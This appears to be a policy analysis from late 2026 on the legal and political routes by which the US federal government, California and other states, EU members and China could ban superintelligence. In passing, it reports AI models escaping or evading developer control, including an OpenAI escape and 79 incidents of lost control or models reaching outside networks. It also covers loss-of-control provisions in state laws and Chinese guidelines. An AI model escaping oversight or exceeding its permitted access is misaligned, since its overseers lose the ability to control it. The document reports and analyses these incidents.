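On 14 September Trump called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Eight days later, at the UN General Assembly, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won superintelligence would win, Roll Call reports. He also prefers "superintelligence" as a name for AI, complaining that "artificial" suggests something fake. If he uses the word for AI in general, a bill to ban superintelligence may sound to him and his supporters like a bill to ban AI.

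On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force suggests that the administration sees advanced AI mainly as a security matter. That could lead it to restrict particular models again, as it did with Anthropic's in June. It is not a sign of a ban, because governments usually want to keep a technology they consider decisive for national security.

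Trump sounded milder in November. Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A permanent ban is among the most robust forms of regulation, so he would almost certainly veto one in its present form.

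His condition about China leaves room for a limit that binds both countries, since that would not put the United States behind. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. When Xi visited Washington in September, Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with him, and Khanna called for an agreement on inspections and safety standards. If Trump and Xi reached such a deal, many Republicans who now oppose domestic limits could support a law to carry it out. But Trump would have to want the deal first, and at the UN that same week he described superintelligence as a race the United States was winning.

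### What a president could do alone

Only Congress can create a federal crime, so a president cannot ban superintelligence by executive order alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president can, however, use powers that Congress has already granted.

Export controls are the strongest of these powers. A deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill, and the Commerce Department used export controls in June to restrict Anthropic's models. But they apply to goods and technology that reach foreigners, so a laboratory that employed only Americans and did not share its system could probably continue its work.

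The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information from industry. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, without needing a vote in Congress. An order based on the same law could help the government find a dangerous project, but it would be a weak basis for stopping one.

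If a president forbade the development of ASI under emergency powers, the order would count as an enacted ban for as long as the courts let it stand. Companies would sue immediately, citing the steel case. The president who signed the order, or the next one, could also revoke it.

Even after passing a ban, Congress would depend on the president, because the executive enforces the laws. In April 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. The law took effect on 19 January 2025, and the next day the newly inaugurated Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it. He repeatedly extended that instruction while his officials negotiated a sale. A superintelligence ban that Congress forced on an unwilling president could also go unenforced.

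The TikTok vote is also a reason for caution about how quickly Congress might turn against superintelligence. The House approved the first version of the TikTok bill by 352 votes to 65, so it can restrict a popular technology when members see a threat to national security. But Congress passed that ban because of rivalry with China, which is the main argument against banning superintelligence.

### What could change the count

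A narrow measure would have the best chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill, because Congress passes one every year and presidents are reluctant to veto it. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his ten first-term vetoes. A shutdown power or a limit on automated AI research could be added to the defence bill more easily than a permanent ban that also creates a new department.

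Trump can also change his mind when his own party moves. For months in 2025 he opposed a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Once it became clear that the House would pass the bill, he told Republicans to vote for it, and he signed it in November. Republican voters had been demanding those files for years, and they have not yet put similar pressure on their party over superintelligence. An AI system that killed Americans, or left millions of them without power or wages, might produce that kind of pressure within weeks.

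Without such a shock, the Democrats' best chance comes after the 2028 election. Progressives already want the party's presidential candidates to prioritize a ban, and Sanders said in September that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). If a supporter of a ban won the presidency, the threat of a veto would end when they took office on 20 January 2029, but the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

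## Whether a US state could act before Congress

A US state is not a country, so a state ban would not settle which country bans superintelligence first. But California could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta directly, which no foreign parliament can do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the state as home to a majority of the industry's largest companies.

States have also banned things that Congress could never agree to ban. California outlawed human reproductive cloning for five years in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002. State legislatures can also act quickly. In August 2025, California's lawmakers passed new congressional maps in four days, and voters approved them that November.

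### What California and New York already require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of the risks they see in models they use only internally. Britain and the EU would find these summaries useful if they had to enforce a ban. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

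SB 53 doesn't forbid any model. A developer whose plan accepted a high level of risk would comply as long as it published the plan and followed it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. Large developers must register with the state, and the deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public won't see those reports, because the law exempts them from public records rules. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The act therefore covers loss of control, but only requires developers to plan for it and report it.

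The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the closest either state had come to a prohibition, but the clause was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

New York is still hiring staff to enforce what remains of the RAISE Act. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul announced the hire in September and said the state could also require a kill switch. In November, Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by AEI, a conservative think tank, groups all three laws under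 transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The nearest things to a state ban

Two bills that California senators introduced on 7 December 2026 go well beyond those laws. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that Jerry McNerney's bill would pause the development of recursive self-improvement, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) confirms the main point of this local report. McNerney's bill is the closest thing to a superintelligence ban in any state legislature, but like Ro Khanna's federal proposal, it restricts only one precursor, and only temporarily.

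Josh Becker's California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow AI self-improvement without stopping it. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of its compute that a company could use for self-improvement and require it to wait before using a new model to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

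A cap on the share of chips a company can use for self-improvement doesn't limit the number it can use. If the limit were 20%, a company with 500,000 chips could use 100,000 of them for self-improvement, and it could double that number by doubling its total. Officials could respond at the quarterly reviews by cutting the share, if they have the staff and are willing to do it each time.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring Becker's bill. In November his office sued OpenAI over the summer's escape, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests. According to Focal News, OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks. Evidence from that case could also help defend a state ban in court, because it concerns a Californian company and incidents that actually happened.

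| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Could it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | No |
| Oldham initiative (California) | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Yes, by refusing an increase in capability |
| Becker bill (California) | Introduced | It could slow or delay one |
| McNerney bill (California) | Introduced | Yes, if the project relied on self-improving AI |

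The legislature could pass either bill in 2027 but has until the end of August 2028. Xavier Becerra, who takes over from Gavin Newsom as governor in January, would then have up to about a month to decide. As California's attorney general, Becerra sued the first Trump administration more than 100 times, so a fight with the federal government may not deter him.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in September he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived that bill's kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) describes a further order that he planned in December so that agencies could start preparing to enforce new AI laws before the legislature passed them.

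### Going to the voters

Twenty-one states let citizens propose a statute and vote on it. In California, the governor can't veto a statute passed this way, and the legislature can't amend it without voter approval unless the measure allows that. Both rules would appeal to a campaign that expected lobbyists to weaken its bill late in the legislative process.

In December 2025 a Californian, Alexander Oldham, proposed something close to a ban. His *California AI Worker Protection Act* (2026) would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records that companies would have had to notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities, and that the commission could have limited the expansion if it found the company's safety plan inadequate. This was a strict form of licensing, since it covered development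 as well as release. The state cleared the proposal for signature gathering on 5 February 2026, and Oldham withdrew it three weeks later.

He would have needed 546,651 valid signatures. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* gives a 2024 average cost of $15.08 per required signature, which brings the total to about $8.2 million. The AI safety groups that spent heavily on the midterms could afford that.

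They would have more trouble with the companies' response. In December 2025, OpenAI filed an initiative on chatbots and children to compete with a stricter one from a children's advocacy group. Each included a clause that would cancel any other AI safety measure receiving fewer votes on the same ballot. If an industry group answered a ban with a guardrails measure of that kind, voters would face much the same choice as in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where respondents preferred guardrails to a ban by three to one. The companies could also spend heavily on advertising. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and their allies spent more than $200 million to pass a California ballot measure that exempted them from a state employment law.

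The next regular statewide election for such ballot measures is in November 2028, so a ban passed that way would probably come later than one passed as an ordinary bill, unless the state called a special election.

### Washington's attempts to block state laws

Preemption, the rule that federal law can displace state law on the same subject, is the most direct threat to a state ban. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" until 2035 (IVN, *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban*). The Senate considered a five-year version but removed the whole provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A week later, state senator McNerney urged his colleagues to write AI laws that could survive the next attempt at preemption (Wu 2025, *Craft Congress-Proof AI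 Law, State Senator Says*).

After another attempt to block state AI laws failed in Congress that autumn, President Trump tried to do so without it. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act conflict with federal rules and are therefore overridden. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, a lawyer who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

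Butler is right about the order itself, which only tells federal lawyers to go to court, where they still need a federal statute or a constitutional rule to win. But a lawsuit can lead a state to weaken its law without a ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any judge had decided the case. Local businesses had also been asking for a weaker law, so the lawsuits may have only hastened the change.

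Congress could override state AI laws, which the president can't do. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden some of them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for a version that would let stronger state laws stand.

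An ASI ban falls under none of the three areas. The FRONTIER Act could therefore displace a law like SB 53 and still leave a state free to prohibit superintelligence, though if the ban required inspections, a company would surely argue that it amounts to a transparency rule. A broader preemption law could block a state ban, but it would need 60 votes in the Senate, the same threshold that makes a federal ban so difficult to pass.

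### If California banned ASI

Suppose California passes a law in 2027 that makes it a crime to develop ASI in the state and forbids fully automated AI research. The most likely plaintiffs are the Justice Department's task force and a laboratory or trade association. They would ask a federal judge in California to suspend the law before it took effect. The judge would consider whether they were likely to win, whether they would suffer harm that money could not repair, and where the public interest lay.

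To challenge the law in court, a company would first have to show that the law threatened it. That would be easy for the ban on automated research, because the laboratories are openly pursuing such research. To challenge the ban on ASI, a company would have to tell a judge that it intended to build a system the state defines as able to overpower the government. Its lawyers would much prefer to argue that the definition is too vague.

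A court deciding whether federal law preempts a state ban would look for a federal statute that conflicts with it, and there is currently none on superintelligence. In 1976 California forbade new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste, and in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the law against a similar challenge. Nobody has started building a nuclear plant there since. The Court accepted the moratorium because California's stated reason was economic. A moratorium based on safety would have failed, because Congress had reserved nuclear safety to federal regulators. A superintelligence ban has no plausible purpose other than safety, so it would be vulnerable if Congress ever gave AI safety to a federal agency in the same way.

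The Justice Department would probably add that the ban interferes with foreign policy, because the president regards superintelligence as a race with China. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's diplomacy. But in that case the president had signed agreements with other governments. A speech about winning a race is a much weaker basis for striking down a state law, and an agreement between Trump and Xi to limit AI would hardly conflict with a ban.

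The Constitution's commerce clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against outsiders or burden that trade excessively. A Californian ban on development would fall hardest on the state's own companies, so discrimination would be difficult to prove. The court would then ask whether the burden on customers elsewhere was clearly excessive compared with the local benefit. The companies would have a good argument that the ban does little to protect Californians, because the same project could move to Texas, where a loss of control would endanger them just as much. Still, judges have grown reluctant to do this kind of weighing. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped crates, although almost all of the affected farms were in other states.

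The outcome of a free speech challenge is harder to predict. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California treated an encryption program's source code as protected speech, but the full court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Two years after the panel's ruling, an appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. By that reasoning a state could probably forbid a training run, which is more an industrial process than a message, but would have far more trouble forbidding a scientist to publish a method. A California law copied from ControlAI's draft, which includes a broad offence of facilitating ASI, would face this problem.

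A narrow ban on developing ASI would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, but courts would probably strike down some clauses of a broad one. The litigation could take years, and if the judge suspended the law at the start, the state couldn't enforce it in the meantime.

### Moving the work to another state

AI companies could easily move their chips out of California, since many are already elsewhere. OpenAI's best-known data centre is in Texas, and xAI trains its models in Tennessee. But a law covering any project directed from California would still apply to these sites. To avoid it, a company would also have to move its researchers.

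Tesla's experience suggests that moving engineers out of California is harder than moving a headquarters. The company moved its head office to Texas in 2021, then opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023 because the engineers were there. California also refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees joining a competitor, so staff who didn't want to leave could easily find other work. But if the ban covered only ASI, a company might need to move only a few hundred specialists to Austin or Seattle, and the rest of its staff could keep selling ordinary products from San Francisco.

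Even a partial measure would worry California's governor, because the state draws much of its income tax from a small number of very high earners, many of them paid in technology shares. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) puts the sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms at $2.5 trillion. If the state drove its laboratories away, losses of that kind would reduce its tax revenue.

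The pork case suggests how California could reach companies that leave. It could forbid the sale in the state of AI systems whose developers were building ASI anywhere, and few companies would want to give up nearly 40 million customers. Such a law would be much riskier in court than a ban on local development, because it would use sales in California to control research in states like Texas. Some of the judges who accepted the pork rule might see that as one state governing another.

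## How much room EU law leaves its member states

An EU member state has much the same problem as California, because EU law overrides national law when they conflict. But a member state is a country, so a ban enacted by Denmark or France could count as the first national ban. The EU could also pass a ban itself, which would cover all 27 member states at once.

### Could the EU ban ASI?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including scoring people on their social behaviour, reading employees' emotions at work and manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm, but it does not list superintelligence. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026).

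Adding superintelligence to the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act would achieve less than campaigners want. Almost every prohibition there covers three acts: placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, so a laboratory in Paris could not legally run a superintelligence even for itself. It could still train one, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release. To ban development, legislators would have to amend that exemption too.

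*Article 112* requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider every year whether the list in Article 5 needs changing. The Commission's first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), notes that Article 5 "may only be modified through a legislative amendment". The Commission would have to propose the amendment, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, would have to approve it. In the Council, a law normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Four countries can block it if they have more than 35% of the population together. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland have about 39%.

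The May 2026 review doesn't mention superintelligence. Most member states in the consultation saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, but they answered a year earlier, when the prohibitions had applied for only three months. The Commission set two conditions for a new prohibition. The AI practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way Article 5 doesn't cover, and other EU laws must leave a gap. Superintelligence could arguably meet both conditions.

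Evidence would be harder to supply. The Commission looked at 3,791 incidents recorded in a database between January 2024 and May 2025, setting aside hypothetical ones. That method works for harmful products already on sale, but not for a system nobody has built. The next review was due in 2026 and could at least consider the summer's break-ins. One unnamed member state had already suggested banning AI intended to develop or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure, which comes close to the hacking precursor in the British and American proposals. The Commission thought existing laws probably covered the risk but marked it for further monitoring.

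### Adding a prohibition in six months

The EU has changed Article 5 once, and did so quickly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the "digital omnibus" on AI to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. Around the new year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Legislators responded by adding a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent, or that make child sexual abuse material.

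In March, the Parliament backed a position that included the ban by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Parliament and Council signed the final text on 8 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December. The Commission published its review, which identified a possible gap on this subject, 13 days after the negotiators had agreed to fill it.

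A scandal can therefore produce an EU-wide prohibition in about six months if a suitable bill is already going through. In this case, though, the victims were easy to identify and few companies wanted to defend the product. Legislators also took care not to restrict research. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" of image generators. A superintelligence ban would have to restrict development itself.

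The rest of the package loosened the Act. It delayed the rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped steer the package through, told the Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" (European Parliament, *AI Act*). Some critics wanted the package to go further. Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly gave itself more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

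An EU ban on developing ASI would also need a legal basis. The omnibus rests on Article 114 of the EU's main treaty, which allows the EU to align national laws so that the single market works. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did not help the market work. Four years later it upheld a ban on selling oral tobacco, partly because some members had already banned the product and national rules were diverging. By that reasoning, a national ban on ASI would strengthen the legal case for a European one.

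### Taking a model off the market

The Commission can already act against a single model. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. According to the Commission's guidance, the rules cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters.

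The Commission could pull a dangerous chatbot from sale in the EU, so an American laboratory would have to comply or give up a market of 450 million people. But this power is of little use against a model that a company keeps for its own experiments, because the obligations on general-purpose models generally begin with release. A company could still be training a chatbot's successor in the EU after the Commission had withdrawn the original.

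### The argument for a national ban

Suppose Denmark made it a crime to develop ASI on Danish soil and said nothing about selling AI. The government's lawyers would argue as follows:

1. The AI Act sets common rules for placing AI on the market and using it, so a member can't outlaw a chatbot that complies with them. The Danish law leaves sales alone.
2. Article 2(8) puts research, testing and development before release outside the Act, except for tests in real-world conditions.
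3. Article 2(3) leaves members' powers over national security untouched.
4. The EU has therefore not regulated the development of ASI, and members may legislate on whatever the EU has left alone.

The omnibus changed neither exemption. Member states' laws on other kinds of research also differ widely. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 punishes cloning a human embryo with up to five years in prison, while Belgium lets scientists create embryos for some research.

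The Act's first recital poses the most difficulty for Denmark. It describes the Act as preventing members from imposing "restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorises them. A company would argue that the EU exempted development to leave developers free, and that Denmark can't take that freedom away. Recitals help judges interpret a law but can't override its articles, and if the Act doesn't apply to development, it is hard to see how it could forbid a national rule on development. Nobody has tested this question in the Court of Justice.

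The company could add that the Act does regulate development to some extent. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will cross 10^25 operations, and in its guidelines the Commission expects providers to manage the risks of the largest models from the start of training. This argument is stronger for a model that a laboratory plans to market than for one it plans to keep for internal use, which is the case that worries campaigners most.

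Citing national security would free Denmark from EU law less than it seems. In 2020 several governments told the Court that EU law did not apply to their surveillance rules for phone and internet companies, because the rules protected national security. The Court disagreed because the rules imposed duties on private firms, as a ban on developing ASI would.

A narrow ban on development would probably survive the AI Act, but a Danish copy of the Sanders–Casar bill would not, because it would also forbid companies to possess or deploy models that the Act allows them to sell. The treaty lets members adopt new rules stricter than the EU's only if they have fresh scientific evidence about the environment or working conditions and a problem specific to their country, and superintelligence meets neither condition.

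### Free movement and the three-month wait

Even where the AI Act does not apply, Denmark would have to respect free movement. A French company that wanted to open a laboratory in Copenhagen could complain that the ban restricted its right to set up business there. Member states may restrict that right to protect public security or similar interests, if the measure is suitable and goes no further than necessary.

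Denmark would not have to show that other member states shared its fears. In 2004 the Court of Justice upheld an order by the authorities in Bonn against a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other, although the game was legal elsewhere. It was enough that the German authorities considered the game an affront to human dignity. Denmark would find it harder to prove that a ban was suitable, meaning that it would achieve its aim, because a laboratory could open in Malmö instead, half an hour away by train in Sweden. Denmark's best reply is that a country can stop only what happens on its own soil.

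The government would also have to notify the European Commission of its draft and then wait three months. An EU directive requires this for draft rules that prohibit making or using a product, or providing an online service. If the Commission or another member objects, the wait for a product ban can grow to six months. If the Commission announces that it plans its own law on the subject, the wait can reach a year. An exception for urgent and unforeseeable threats to public safety might apply after a serious accident.

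Lawyers could argue over whether an unfinished model is a product, but not notifying the Commission of a ban would be risky, because since a 1996 ruling national judges have had to refuse to enforce rules that their government should have notified and didn't. Italy notified its draft AI law in 2024, received objections from the Commission about overlaps with the AI Act, and revised the text before passing it in September 2025. The final law makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime, so a member state can still add its own criminal law in this area.

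Denmark could also enact the ban despite an objection. A Danish judge might then refuse to apply it, and the Commission could sue Denmark, though such cases usually take years. Only someone with a reason to sue could bring a private challenge, and no company is known to be trying to build ASI in Denmark.

### What Italy did, and what happened with crops

Italy has twice acted alone against a chatbot. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had told it that DeepSeek did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it.

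These orders show how fast a national regulator can move, but they are poor precedents for a ban. Italy used powers that EU data protection law gives every member state. It could act alone partly because neither company then had a European base. OpenAI has since set up in Ireland, so the Irish regulator now takes the lead on complaints about it. The omnibus also centralises more of the AI Act by having the AI Office in Brussels supervise many systems whose provider also built the underlying model.

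Genetically modified crops are a closer match. The EU approved an insect-resistant maize for cultivation in 1998, but several members banned it and spent years defending their bans. French courts struck down France's more than once. In 2015 the EU changed the law to let members forbid the growing of approved crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without proving that the crops were dangerous. Seventeen countries, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark, used the new power within months.

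The opt-out covered only cultivation. Later in 2015 the European Parliament rejected a similar power over the sale and use of modified food and feed, because it would have broken up the single market. An equivalent clause in the AI Act could let members ban the development of ASI while every approved product stayed on sale across the EU, and it would remove most of the legal doubts about a Danish ban. But the crop opt-out took almost five years to go from proposal to law, and members had banned modified crops long before it passed.

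### Who in Europe has asked for a ban

EU politicians have shown much less interest in a superintelligence ban than British ones. It is hard to find a sitting member of the European Parliament or of an EU country's parliament who has publicly endorsed one. Mary Robinson signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but she left the Irish presidency in 1997.

In September 2026, Sakis Arnaoutoglou, a Greek socialist MEP, asked the Commission who would apply the brakes if AI began to develop the next AI, according to iefimerida's *Αρναούτογλου προς Κομισιόν* (2026). The question concerns recursive self-improvement but doesn't commit anyone to prohibiting it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has made a pledge on AI, though Euronews questioned in the headline of *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) whether the EU could curtail the technology.

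On 12 November the Parliament went a little further, voting 405 to 133 to call for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports. The resolution is not binding, and it also asks the EU to "scale up European technology". The nuclear model is also ambiguous, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons and barred the others from acquiring any.

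### Five members compared

| Country | What it would put at risk | What might help or hinder a ban |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral; large data-centre pledges | Prefers voluntary international commitments |
| Germany | Industry's access to foreign models | Constitution protects freedom of research |
| Netherlands | ASML, and through it a stake in Mistral | Already restricts ASML's exports |
| Ireland | American companies' European offices and taxes | Few alternatives to that income |
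| Denmark | Little frontier development | Has gone first against the Commission before |

France has the most to lose because Mistral is the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models. President Emmanuel Macron has chosen diplomacy. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A government that wanted a ban probably wouldn't have started with a text that OpenAI could accept, although the shared warnings could help a later agreement. France elects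 a new president in spring 2027, and Macron can't stand again.

Germany's exposure is more indirect, and its constitution is the bigger obstacle to a ban. The Basic Law protects freedom of research and omits the usual clause letting parliament limit it by ordinary law. A ban would therefore have to rest on another constitutional value, most obviously the state's duty to protect life. German judges have accepted limits on research before, but they would want good evidence of the danger.

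The Dutch government has shown that it will restrict its most valuable technology company. In 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of some ASML chip-making machines, for security reasons and after pressure from Washington. But ASML depends on demand for more powerful chips, and in September 2025 it paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral. A Dutch ban would therefore hurt a company that matters to the national economy. It would also stop very little frontier research at home.

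Ireland may be the least likely of the five to go first, even though it has no large frontier developer of its own. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all run European operations from Dublin, and a few American multinationals pay a large share of the country's corporation tax. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, which has made them unpopular with some voters, but resenting data centres is very different from wanting to ban ASI.

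Denmark is the most plausible of the five. Gefion, its best-known AI supercomputer, has about 1,500 advanced Nvidia chips, a tiny fraction of what the leading laboratories use. In 2003 Denmark became the first country to restrict industrial trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. The Commission began legal action, dropped it in 2007, and in 2019 adopted a similar limit for the whole EU. The trans-fat rule had strong medical evidence behind it, and no Danish government has shown any sign of wanting a superintelligence ban. A government that wanted one could notify the Commission of a short bill against developing superintelligence and, if nobody objected, put it to a final vote three months later.

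## China's ability to impose a ban by administrative order

China's leaders could forbid the development of ASI by administrative order within weeks. Unlike leaders in the EU or the United States, they would not have to notify the European Commission or win over a hostile Senate, and no Chinese court has the power to annul such an order. They have shut down large industries this way. In their statements on advanced AI, however, they express both a real worry about losing control and a firm commitment to developing it quickly.

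### From a Party decision to a closed office

In China the Communist Party decides policy and the state carries it out. Xi Jinping chairs the Party commission that oversees cyberspace, whose office is also the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots. A decision there can become binding in several ways. The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue a regulation. Ministries can issue a joint notice, often signed by ten or so agencies so that banks, police and market regulators act at the same time. Where an activity needs a licence, officials can stop granting it.

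Local governments do most of the enforcement, usually through a campaign with targets and a deadline. Officials inspect companies and report the totals to their superiors, and their careers can depend on the results. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration ran a campaign of this kind against the misuse of AI, and in the first stage it took action against more than 3,500 apps and other products.

The legislature is a weaker check in China than in any of the countries discussed so far. The National People's Congress has almost 3,000 members, meets once a year and has never rejected a government bill. But only the Congress or its Standing Committee can create a crime. An administrative order could therefore close a laboratory and fine its owners, but it couldn't make developing ASI punishable by prison. The Standing Committee meets about every two months and often considers a bill three times,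 so a criminal ban would probably take several months.

Whether China had enacted the first ban would depend on the type of document it issued. A State Council regulation or a decision by the National People's Congress Standing Committee would clearly count. A joint ministry notice is a borderline case, since it binds companies in practice but ranks below a formal regulation. A Party document alone would not count, though Chinese companies would obey it.

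### What the state already controls

Since March 2022, China has required companies to register recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos or news, if they can influence public opinion. Companies must file the details within ten working days of launch. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services have similar influence have had to pass a security assessment and file the model before launch. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had accepted filings for 302 services. An app built on a model already on file needs only a simpler registration with a local office.

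Most of the assessment concerns what a chatbot tells people. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, with subversion of the state listed among the first. A company could pass without anyone checking whether its model can break into computers or improve itself. Guidelines issued in May 2026 came closer to addressing those capabilities. They call for developers of AI agents to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

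These rules don't let officials routinely see models that companies never release, but officials can still intervene informally. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told China's largest technology companies, without publishing a rule, to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A similar message to a handful of laboratories could halt a training programme, and outsiders might never learn of it.

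### Three earlier bans

China's reputation for speed rests on cases like the ones below, and they are less uniform than the reputation suggests.

| Ban | Time taken | How well it held | Where the activity went |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit tutoring in school subjects | Two months from Party approval to publication in July 2021 | 92% of physical centres closed within seven months, by official count | Private homes, often at higher prices |
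| Cryptocurrency | Four months from a cabinet-level warning to a full ban in September 2021, but almost eight years from the first restrictions | Mining collapsed, then partly returned | The United States, Kazakhstan, hidden sites and foreign exchanges |
| Implanting gene-edited embryos | 25 months from the scandal to a criminal law in December 2020 | No further births known in China | No known move |

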